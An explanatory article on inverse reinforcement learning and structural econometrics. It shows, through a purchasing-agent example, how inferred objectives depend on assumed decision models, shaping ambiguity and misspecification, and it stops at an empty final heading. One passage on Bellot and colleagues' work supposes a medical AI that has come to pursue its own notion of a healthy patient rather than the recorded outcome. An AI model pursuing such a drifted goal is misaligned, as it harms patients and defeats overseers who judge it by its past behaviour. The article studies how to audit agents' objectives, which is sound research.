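# Inferring AI agents' objectives from suboptimal or inertial behaviour

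## What does it mean to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour?

Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour means working out what it is trying to bring about from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or an AI system. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018) define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify them by hand. Economists do much the same in structural estimation, where they fit the preferences, beliefs and constraints of an explicit model of choice to data on what people did. Every method in either field needs some assumption about how objectives turn into actions, and most assume that the agent chooses well, or nearly so. But real agents often misjudge or overlook things, or carry on with whatever they did last time.

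Suppose a purchasing agent, human or software, orders the same part every week from one of two suppliers. For a long time supplier A was cheaper, and the agent bought from A. Then supplier B cut its price to $9 a unit, against A's $10, but the agent kept ordering from A. It may value something about A, such as quicker delivery, at more than a dollar a unit. It may not have noticed the new price. Or it may just be copying last week's order.

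All three readings fit the same order book, but they predict different behaviour later. An agent that values A's delivery will stay with A until the price gap exceeds what the delivery is worth to it, and if a strike at A forces it to buy from B for a week, it will return to A afterwards. An agent working from an old price list will switch once it receives the new one. An agent that repeats its last choice may ignore the new list, and after the strike it may well stay with B, because B is now the supplier it used last.

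### States, actions, rewards and policies

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A *state*, s, is everything about the situation that bears on the choice: here, the two prices and the stock in the warehouse. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do, such as order from A. The *transition probabilities*, p(s′|s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ next; an order placed with a slow supplier makes an empty warehouse next week more likely. The *reward function*, r(s, a), gives a number for how much the agent values taking action a in state s, and it is the usual formal stand-in for an objective. The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on next period's reward relative to this period's. Finally, the *policy*, π(a|s), is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. (Economists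 also use "policy" for a government measure such as a tax rate, which makes the two literatures confusing to read side by side.)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the purchasing agent's observer leaves last week's supplier out of the state, no policy in the model can depend on it, so the observer has ruled out habit before examining any orders.

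An action is worth more, or less, than its immediate reward, because it also changes what comes next. The *action value* Q adds the two together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. For an agent that chooses optimally, V(s′) is the largest Q available in s′.

Suppose the agent buys 100 units a week, so B saves it 100 dollars now. Suppose also that B's slower delivery raises the chance of running out next week by 10 percentage points, and that running out costs 2,000 dollars. Then B's advantage is 100 − 200γ dollars. An agent that cares only about this week (γ = 0) should buy from B, and an agent with γ close to 1 should buy from A. Both agents have the objective of losing as little money as possible, and they differ only in γ, the weight they put on next week.

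### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem starts from the objective. Given r, p and γ, and a rule by which values produce choices, work out the policy:

π = f(r, p, γ)

The rule f is the *decision model*, the observer's assumption about how a reward function turns into a policy. In the simplest model, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q. A common alternative is softmax choice, in which actions with higher Q are more probable but not certain. Skalse and Abate (2024) call f the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and report that most IRL algorithms assume either optimal choice or one of two versions of noisy optimality.

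In the inverse problem, the observer has the policy, or in practice a finite record of states and actions, and looks for a reward function r that would have produced it. Because r affects the data only through f, assuming a different f yields a different r from the same record.

The supplier case illustrates this. If we ignore the future and assume that the agent values money dollar for dollar, we can let q be the extra value it places on a unit from A. An observer who assumes optimal choice reasons that the agent would order from A only if q − 10 is at least −9, so q must be at least 1, and concludes that the agent will pay at least a dollar more per unit for something about A. But if the agent chooses optimally while believing that B still charges 11, q need only be at least −1, so an agent that sees no difference between the suppliers (q = 0) also fits the record. Similarly, if the choice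 rule gives a bonus b to the supplier the agent used last, and that bonus is not part of what the agent values, the record requires only that q + b be at least 1, so q can again be zero. More orders at the same prices would not help the observer choose between these explanations.

An inferred reward therefore always depends on an assumption about how the agent chooses. If the reward is known instead, behaviour can reveal something else, such as the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. They assumed that a server wants to win the game and used the directions of the serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. This works because there is little doubt about what a tennis professional wants, whereas the observer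 doesn't know the purchasing agent's objective.

Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to get the decision model right outside very narrow domains, at least for people, because a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. If they are right, the assumed model always differs somewhat from the real agent, and how much harm this does depends on what the observer wants the reward function for.

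### Imitation, prediction and judgement

Sometimes the observer only wants a machine that does what the expert does. This is the aim of Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their example is driving, where demonstrating the task is easier than writing down how a driver should trade off the many things that matter. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish this apprenticeship task from cases where knowing the rewards is a goal in itself. Skalse and Abate write that, for imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real ones, so long as they help the machine imitate the demonstrator.

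A second reason to infer an agent's reward is to predict what the agent would do under changed conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. In that model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Copying existing behaviour could not have produced this forecast, because nobody had yet faced the new taxes. Rawat and Rust also cite field experiments on people in which a model estimated from the control group alone accurately predicted how the treated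 group would change its behaviour.

The observer may also want to judge the objective itself, to decide whether to leave the agent in charge of the purchasing budget. An objective that is acceptable in one task may matter much more in the next. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an artificial agent that must act for a human in a sequence of tasks and receives a new demonstration each time its choices surprise the human.

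A wrong reward function can serve imitation perfectly and fail at everything else, and Rawat and Rust give an extreme example. Take the observed policy and define a new reward

r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s)

so that an action's reward is just the logarithm of how often the agent took it. Under softmax choice this reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, with no error at all. Yet it is not the true reward. With the scale of the randomness set to one, it works out as

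r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The formula counts everything the agent expected to follow from an action as part of the reward for the action itself. An agent with reward r̂ would have no reason to plan ahead, since every state would be worth zero to it.

Suppose the purchasing agent buys from A only because A delivers overnight, which keeps the warehouse stocked. The reward r̂ treats ordering from A as good in itself. As long as A delivers overnight, a copy built on r̂ orders correctly every week. Then A moves its depot and deliveries take ten days. The real agent switches to B, but r̂ still predicts that it will order from A, because the reward reflects the old delivery times. An auditor who read r̂ as a statement of motive would wrongly conclude that the agent likes supplier A, when it only wanted to keep the warehouse stocked.

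The same thing happens in simulation. Rawat and Rust report an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". A controller trained to match the demonstrator's pattern of states and actions failed completely once two of the legs were disabled. A method designed to separate the reward from the mechanics of the training environment recovered a reward that the ant could use to learn a new, crawling gait. Skalse and Abate's theory supports a similar conclusion. They show that, for the standard decision models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm in the environment where the reward was learned, but that this is not guaranteed in a new one.

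Of the three uses, judgement requires the most accurate inference. Rawat and Rust point to results showing that certain forecasts are the same under every candidate reward function, so prediction can sometimes succeed without the true one. A person judging the agent's objective needs the true reward function, because that is what they are judging. For example, an agent that improperly favours A and an agent that never saw the new price list may yield the same forecast for next quarter, but the first needs replacing and the second needs a working price feed.

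### Two origins

Economists studied this problem first, using the idea of revealed preference, which is that people's choices show what they want. Someone who buys tea when coffee was available at the same price presumably prefers tea. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats IRL as related to this idea, except that work on eliciting preferences has mostly studied single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences in which each choice affects the next.

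*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) did much to move economics from modelling single choices to modelling sequences of them. It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. As the economist Iskhakov describes the problem, each bus came into the shop once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. The state is the engine's mileage, which replacement resets to zero. The reward is the negative of the chosen option's cost. Rust admitted that few readers would care about Zurcher or his engines, but he wanted a simple, concrete case to demonstrate his method. The method solves the forward problem for each candidate reward and keeps the candidate whose predicted choices best fit the recorded ones. This approach became a branch of structural econometrics called dynamic discrete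 choice.

Rust also tested and rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher weighed only the current month's costs. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in how the original data had reached later researchers, and found modest differences in the estimates but essentially the same p-values. Even in this textbook case, the researcher had to test for or assume a discount factor as well as the costs.

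In machine learning, the usual starting points are Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, *optimal* behaviour, both to understand what a natural system such as an animal is optimising and to train machines from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust say the two fields began independently but converged mathematically. They were not entirely independent, since Russell's abstract already cited Rust and the economist Thomas Sargent.

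The fields still disagree about why behaviour looks random. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always chooses optimally, but its choices look random because it sees things the observer cannot. In IRL, the agent itself typically randomises, and some versions treat this randomness as error. Both approaches assume the agent is close to optimal, which Rawat and Rust doubt is true of people. They argue that if AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, beats every human, then humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. They also find relatively little work on adapting either field's methods to suboptimal agents.

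An agent can act suboptimally in ways that produce different patterns of choices. Random error scatters choices around the best action without favouring any particular mistake, as when the purchasing agent occasionally clicks on the wrong supplier. Systematic error pushes choices in the same direction whenever the same circumstances arise, as when the agent always uses last quarter's prices. Inertia makes the current choice depend on past choices beyond what the actions' current values explain, as when the agent orders from supplier A this week because it ordered from A last week.

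## What do methods that assume optimal choice recover?

The earliest IRL methods leave no room for error or inertia. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for every reward that would make the observed policy the best one available. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the state, so every action open to the agent earns the same this period, and one action can beat another only through where it leads. Suppose the agent always takes action a₁. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that the reward must then meet. For every state s and every other action a,

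Σ p(s′|s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

In each state, the action the agent chooses must lead to states whose average value is at least as high as that of the states any other action leads to. Under a fixed policy, a state's value V is a discounted sum of the rewards in the states the agent passes through, so these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each rejected action in each state.

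Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies all the optimality conditions, because both sides of each condition are then equal. If rewards may depend on actions as well as states, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else also satisfies them.

The purchasing agent shows how little the inequalities settle. As before, supplier B saves it 100 dollars a week but raises the chance of an empty warehouse next week by 10 percentage points. For simplicity, let A's deliveries never fail, and let next week's stock depend only on this week's supplier. Write κ for what a week with an empty warehouse costs the agent and ℓ for any value it places on dealing with A for its own sake, both in dollars, and set γ to 0.9. Ordering from A is optimal if

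ℓ + 0.09κ ≥ 100

An observer who sees only orders from A learns nothing more than this. The real agent has κ = 2,000 and ℓ = 0, but an agent that doesn't mind an empty warehouse and would pay 100 dollars a week to stay with A meets the same condition.

### Picking one reward out of many

Ng and Russell considered all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. They chose the one that makes this policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This *maximum-margin* rule excludes the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. It also needs a limit on the size of rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the margin by ten.

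Rawat and Rust report a proof by Ramachandran and Amir that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are zero and a few are large. For the purchasing agent, a dollar of ℓ widens the margin by a dollar, while a dollar of κ widens it by nine cents. A rule that selects for a wide margin and small rewards will therefore assign everything to ℓ, which implies that the agent likes supplier A, even though the orders don't support that conclusion over the true one.

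A machine may be able to imitate an expert without recovering the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as money spent and weeks without stock. If a machine's discounted totals of those features match the expert's, it earns as much as the expert whatever the weights are. They therefore showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never finds that reward.

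According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues (2010) had a different objection to margin methods, which require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the chosen features always miss something the expert cared about. If the purchasing agent orders from B even once in a state where it normally orders from A, a method that assumes strict optimality can accept only rewards under which the two suppliers are exactly tied.

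Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian IRL* (2007) replaced the inequalities with probabilities. The observer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each one, and ends with a posterior distribution. When the data don't identify a single reward function, the posterior represents that uncertainty better than a single estimate would. But to calculate these probabilities, the observer needs a decision model that allows for suboptimal actions.

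### The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation

That model is softmax choice. With precision λ,

π(a|s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. (Several of the papers below use λ for the reciprocal, the amount of randomness, so that a large λ there means a noisy agent.) The purchasing agent's Q for A exceeds its Q for B by 80 dollars: it gives up 100 dollars now and avoids an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 180. If λ is 0.025 per dollar, the exponent gap is 2 and the agent orders from A in 88% of weeks. Doubling λ would raise that to 98%.

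If the agent will choose by softmax next week as well, the value of next week must reflect that. The *soft Bellman equation* puts this into V:

V(s) = (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ[r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)])

The bracket is Q(s, a), so V is a smoothed maximum of Q over actions. It always lies above the largest Q, and the excess disappears as λ goes to infinity. At λ = 0.025, if two suppliers were each worth 100 dollars, the soft value of being able to choose between them would be about 128 dollars.

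Bayesian IRL uses the softmax rule with ordinary "hard" values, which assume that the agent will always choose optimally after the current step. Rawat and Rust read this as treating the randomness as optimisation error. Using hard rather than soft values can change the inferred reward. For example, a driver reaches a fork where the left road leads straight home and the right road soon splits into two roads home, and all three routes are equally good. With hard values, both branches of the fork are worth the same, so the model predicts that the driver goes right half the time. With soft values (and no discounting over so short a trip), the further choice adds value to the right branch, so the model predicts that the driver goes right two-thirds of the time, which makes each complete route equally likely. If the driver actually goes right half the time, an observer using hard values infers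 that the routes are equally good, while one using soft values infers that the driver prefers the left route to each of the other two by (1/λ) log 2.

*Maximum causal entropy IRL* (Ziebart et al., 2010) uses the soft version throughout. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it starts from the expert's feature totals. Many policies can match these totals, so the method chooses the one whose actions are the most random, or have the highest *entropy*, to avoid building in any pattern that the data do not require. The result is exactly the softmax policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that also make the observed actions most probable.

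The algorithm repeats three steps. It solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights to get a policy, calculates the feature totals that policy would produce, and adjusts the weights to bring those totals closer to the expert's. In the purchasing case, an observer who began with κ = 1,000 and ℓ = 0 would predict that the agent orders from A in 44% of weeks. The real share is 88%, so the observer would raise κ until the prediction matched.

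On human data this works well for prediction. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied an earlier version to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. However, good route predictions on the same road network don't show that the recovered preferences are the drivers' own.

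### One formula, two stories

Economists had derived the same equations from different assumptions. Dynamic discrete choice models treat anything the agent sees but the observer doesn't, such as a sales call from B or a rumour of a strike at A, as a private shock to the value of each option. Each week the agent picks the option with the largest Q plus shock. If the shocks are independent across options and weeks, and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the agent's choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices, and its expected value obeys the soft Bellman equation.

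The IRL version has no shocks. Its agent maximises its reward plus a bonus of 1/λ times the entropy of its own policy, so in effect it has a taste for randomness. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average shock attached to the option the economist's agent picks. The two agents therefore have the same Q, V and choice probabilities, and data on states and actions can't distinguish them, however much is collected. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' explanation because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention an alternative by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, though that model covers a single decision rather than a sequence.

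The purchasing agent orders from B in 12% of weeks. Whether those orders reflect private shocks or errors makes no difference to a forecast of next month's orders, but it matters to anyone who wants to improve them. If private shocks explain the orders from B, each was the right choice at the time, and always buying from A would cost the agent about 5 dollars a week. If they are errors, as in Bayesian IRL, always buying from A would save it nearly 10 dollars a week.

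### Why the answer is still not unique

Softmax data tell the observer more than optimal choices do. An agent that always picks the best action reveals only which action that is, whereas the frequencies of a softmax agent reveal by how much. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives

log[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = λ[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

An observer who knows λ can convert the purchasing agent's 88% into a gap of exactly 80 dollars. If λ is unknown, the observer also needs something to fix the scale, because doubling every reward and halving the precision would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. In both cases the observer recovers only differences in Q within a single state, not the level of Q in each state or how each difference divides into immediate reward and later value.

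Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent values in the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one per state, and observing the agent for longer doesn't remove them.

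Those free numbers have a simple form. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The agent now pays h(s) on leaving a state and collects the discounted h of the state it arrives in. To see what this does to behaviour, guess that every state's value simply falls by h, so that V_h(s) = V(s) − h(s). Then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

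The terms in h(s′) cancel. The remaining term, −h(s), is the same for every action in state s, so it changes neither the best action nor any softmax probability. Putting Q_h into the soft Bellman equation returns V(s) − h(s), which confirms the guess. Changing the reward in this way is called *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that adding a shaping term, or rescaling the reward by a positive factor, preserves the optimal policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

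For a known environment and a softmax agent, Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the whole of the ambiguity. In the notation used here, the rewards that produce a policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

with one reward for each function v, and v is then the agent's value function. An observer may pick any v at all. For agents that choose optimally the set is larger still, and Skalse and colleagues describe it in full in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

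Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward again, and a numerical example shows how it fails when A moves its depot. Suppose A charges 1,000 dollars a week and B charges 900, and the agent's true objective has κ = 2,000 and ℓ = 0. The table compares that objective with a shaped version, which uses h = −2,000 for the empty warehouse and 0 for the stocked one, and with the log-policy reward. The last two columns show the predicted frequency of orders from A under each reward, before and after the move, which in this example makes A as unreliable as B.

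| Reward (dollars) | A, stocked | B, stocked | A, empty | B, empty | Orders from A before | Orders from A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1,000 | −900 | −3,000 | −2,900 | 88% | 8% |
| Shaped | −1,000 | −1,080 | −1,000 | −1,080 | 88% | 88% |
| Log policy | −5 | −85 | −5 | −85 | 88% | 88% |

The shaped reward omits the cost of an empty warehouse and instead makes B appear 80 dollars more expensive than A, when B is really 100 dollars cheaper. The log-policy reward is the shaped reward with 995 dollars added to every value. Before the move, all three rewards predict the same orders every week in both states. After the move, buying from A no longer has an advantage, and the real agent gives A only 8% of its orders, while the shaped and log-policy rewards still predict 88%.

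### What it takes to pin the reward down

Each remedy adds information that the orders themselves do not contain. The one most common in economics is an *anchor action*, one action in every state whose reward the observer already knows. This supplies n numbers, exactly as many as were missing. Suppose the observer knows what ordering from A is worth in each state, including the 2,000-dollar loss when the warehouse is empty. The frequency of that action then fixes V in every state, through

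V(s) = r(s, A) + γ Σ p(s′|s, A) V(s′) − (1/λ) log π(A|s)

and with V known, every other reward follows. In the example this gives −900 for B with stock and −2,900 without, as it should.

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". An observer who wrongly assumed that ordering from A was worth −1,000 in both states would recover the shaped reward in the table. The model would fit the data perfectly, so the fit would not reveal the error, but the model would fail when the depot moved. The anchor therefore needs a better justification than convenience. Rawat and Rust describe a good example from Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied people reading serialised fiction online. A reader can always stop, and stopping for good plausibly yields no reward then or later. This sets the zero point from which the value of reading on can be measured.

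A parametric form lets the observer recover a reward by ruling out most others beforehand. If the observer assumes that the purchasing agent cares only about money and empty warehouses, κ is the only unknown, and 80 = −100 + 0.09κ gives κ = 2,000. If the agent may also have a liking for A, denoted ℓ, the equation becomes ℓ + 0.09κ = 180, which both (ℓ, κ) = (0, 2,000) and (180, 0) satisfy. The first estimate therefore depends on assuming that ℓ is zero, which an auditor worried about favouritism would want to check. The discount factor needs a similar assumption, because the orders depend only on the product of γ and κ. A more patient agent with a lower stock-out cost could order in the same way.

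Fu and colleagues (2018) recovered a reward that the simulated ant could use after losing two legs, but their method also relies on a restriction of this kind. It learns a reward and a shaping term separately, and the proof that it separates them correctly requires that rewards depend only on the state and that the effects of actions are not random. Rawat and Rust point out that economic applications rarely meet those conditions, since what people pay or gain usually depends on what they do. If the reward can depend on the action, a change in the learned reward can offset a change in the shaping term.

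The observer can avoid fixing rewards in advance by watching the same agent in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, if the reward is the same in both and the transitions or discount factors differ in the right way. The constant never affects behaviour in their model. A's new depot creates such a difference. After the move the two suppliers carry the same risk, so the observer can infer from the drop to 8% that the immediate difference between them is −100 dollars. The remaining 180 dollars of A's earlier advantage must have come from future rewards, which puts the cost of an empty warehouse at 2,000 dollars. This inference needs no anchor and does not assume that ℓ is zero.

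The observer learns nothing from some changes. If both suppliers became 10 percentage points less reliable, the gap between them would stay the same and the agent would still give A 88% of its orders. Small changes help in principle, but they magnify measurement errors. If A's risk rises from zero to 1%, the true share of orders going to A falls from 88% to 82%. An observer whose sample shows 85% would estimate the cost of an empty warehouse at about $1,180 instead of $2,000. Cao and colleagues make the general point that how well the method works in practice depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

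A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. If the agent's contract ends on a known date and it gains nothing from leftover stock, its final order reflects only its immediate preferences. Comparing that order with earlier ones separates those preferences from the value the agent places on future outcomes. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), give the exact conditions. The reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know what the agent gets at the end, and the agent's actions must lead to sufficiently varied states. Other results use experts who plan over different horizons. Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin and colleagues (2017) treat agents that choose optimally, without softmax noise, and show that a suitable set of environments determines a state-only reward up to its scale and an added constant.

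All of these results require the agent to re-optimise each time its environment changes. Suppose that the purchasing agent kept giving A 88% of its orders after the depot moved because it was copying earlier orders. An observer applying the two-environment method would find a reward that fits both periods perfectly, with ℓ = 180 and κ = 0, and would confidently but wrongly conclude that the agent favours A. When no single reward fits both environments, the observer at least knows that some assumption has failed, but here there would be no such sign.

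### When the agent's world model is unknown too

In these results, the observer also knows how the environment works and assumes that the agent does too. Economists call this *rational expectations*. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop part of this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their agent chooses whatever maximises expected reward according to its own world model, meaning its beliefs about cause and effect, which the observer cannot inspect. Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it, a condition they call *grounding*. The main theorems assume that the observer can see the reward and that only the world model is hidden, so the problem is roughly the reverse of the one Cao and colleagues solve.

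The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the record, 40% of patients under each treatment have a certain blood-pressure level. Patients who both have that level and do well make up 20% of everyone on treatment 0 and 40% of everyone on treatment 1. The task is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for people who take a second drug that brings everyone to that level.

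The record covers 40% of these patients. It doesn't show what the AI expects for the other 60%, who would have had a different blood pressure without the drug. The AI might expect anywhere from none to all of them to do well. Its expected success rate is therefore between 20% and 80% for treatment 0, and between 40% and 100% for treatment 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete world models that agree on everything in the record. In one, the success rate is 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. In the other, it is 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0.

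By their first theorem, leaving aside any further information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if the highest success rate the AI could expect from it is below the lowest it could expect from some alternative. Whether the observer can do this depends heavily on how often the record already contains the new condition. If 90% of patients had the relevant blood pressure, and 70% of all patients on one treatment both had it and did well, compared with 30% on the other, the possible success rates would be 70–80% and 30–40%, and the observer could safely predict the choice.

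Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, much as it narrows the set of rewards in Cao and colleagues' theorem. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows some mechanism in its environment will change, without knowing how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. They also show that behaviour can never establish whether the AI considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that it would expect the same outcome had the patient belonged to another group, because any record is compatible with both a perfectly fair AI and a very unfair one.

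These worst-case limits are theoretical and have not been tested on trained systems. An observer with reason to think some world models are more likely than others could still make useful predictions where the theorems guarantee nothing. The limits also become stricter as the assumptions become more realistic. The ranges widen when Bellot and colleagues allow the medical AI's beliefs to be slightly inaccurate, or allow the AI to have come to pursue its own notion of a healthy patient, which usually but not always agrees with the recorded outcome. If the observer can assume nothing about how the AI's real objective relates to the recorded outcome, the AI's past behaviour does not constrain predictions of what it will do in the new environment.

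## What happens when the assumed decision model is wrong?

Random mistakes do little harm to an observer whose decision model allows for them. Leaving the warehouse aside, suppose that both suppliers deliver equally well, but A charges 1,000 dollars a week and B charges 900. A softmax agent with λ = 0.025 and no preference between them apart from price orders from B in 92% of weeks. The other 8% are mistakes, but they occur about as often as the model predicts, so the observer still recovers the 100-dollar gap. Each additional year of orders makes the estimate more precise.

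Now suppose the agent works from an old price list, on which B charges 1,100. It orders from A in 92% of weeks. An observer who thinks the agent knows the current price has to conclude that it has a preference for A worth 200 dollars a week: 100 to cancel B's real saving and another 100 to explain why it chooses A so often. The estimate would typically differ from 200 by about 20 dollars after one year of orders, and by about 5 after twenty years. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because it is the same every week, and only makes the observer more confident in a preference that doesn't exist.

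### Mistakes that look like preferences

A noise term may not account for errors of this kind. In an essay on IRL with misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one unit of effort, finishing it is worth R to her, and each day's delay carries a tiny penalty. A perfectly rational agent would write the paper on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

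Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference models on her choices. One assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives extra weight to immediate effort and rewards. After six days of waiting, the noise-only model gave a very high probability that R was smaller than the effort, meaning that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had been before day one, despite nine days of observation, because the model now explained her whole record as heavy noise. The model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

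Wrong assumptions about what the agent knows also lead an observer to infer the wrong objective. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

An observer can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong objective. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, and may well predict better than an observer who understands the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong. If a short cut to the goal appears, though, the first observer will wrongly expect the person to carry on with the boring task.

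Their other example is harder to deal with because the predictions never fail. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about smoking's effects on his health, or he may believe he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans deny that this shows he values it, and they would expect an AI assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They think standard IRL would not find a person's true values even with endless data from random hypothetical situations.

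This argument rests on an example and won't persuade anyone who thinks a preference is just a stable pattern of choice. Those who accept it need other evidence of what Bob values. Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal that people's choices come closer to their values when they have thought for longer, consulted experts or tried out the options first. They regard turning this into a workable algorithm as an open problem.

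### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far an agent may depart from the standard decision models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Suppose that the agent turns its reward r into a policy by a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the observer ends up with some reward r̂ for which

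f(r̂) = g(r)

The model f is *robust* to g if every r̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to the true r. Skalse and Abate also require that inference with f would yield an equivalent reward if f were the correct model, and that any behaviour g produces is also possible under f.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters when the optimal policy is unattainable and someone has to choose between imperfect ones. The table gives the results for both meanings.

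| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Softmax with hard values | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong λ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong λ only |

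Suppose the purchasing agent picks the better supplier in 90% of weeks, however much better that supplier is. An observer who assumes softmax choice with λ = 0.025 will infer a gap of 88 dollars, whether the true gap is one dollar or ten thousand. The observer is right about which supplier is better in each state, so the inferred reward has the right optimal policy. But the inferred gaps are the wrong size, so the observer may misjudge which of two imperfect policies is worse.

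This guarantee does not cover the agent with the old price list, because that agent usually picks the supplier that is worse for it. It does not cover maximum-entropy agents either. At the fork described earlier, a driver with soft values would usually go right even if the left road were slightly better, because the right road leaves more routes open.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had shown only that such errors could keep the inferred reward from exactly matching the true one. They wrote that if the assumed values were nearly right, the learned reward's optimal policies would "presumably" be similar to those of the true reward, and left the question for later work.

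### How far off the inferred reward can be

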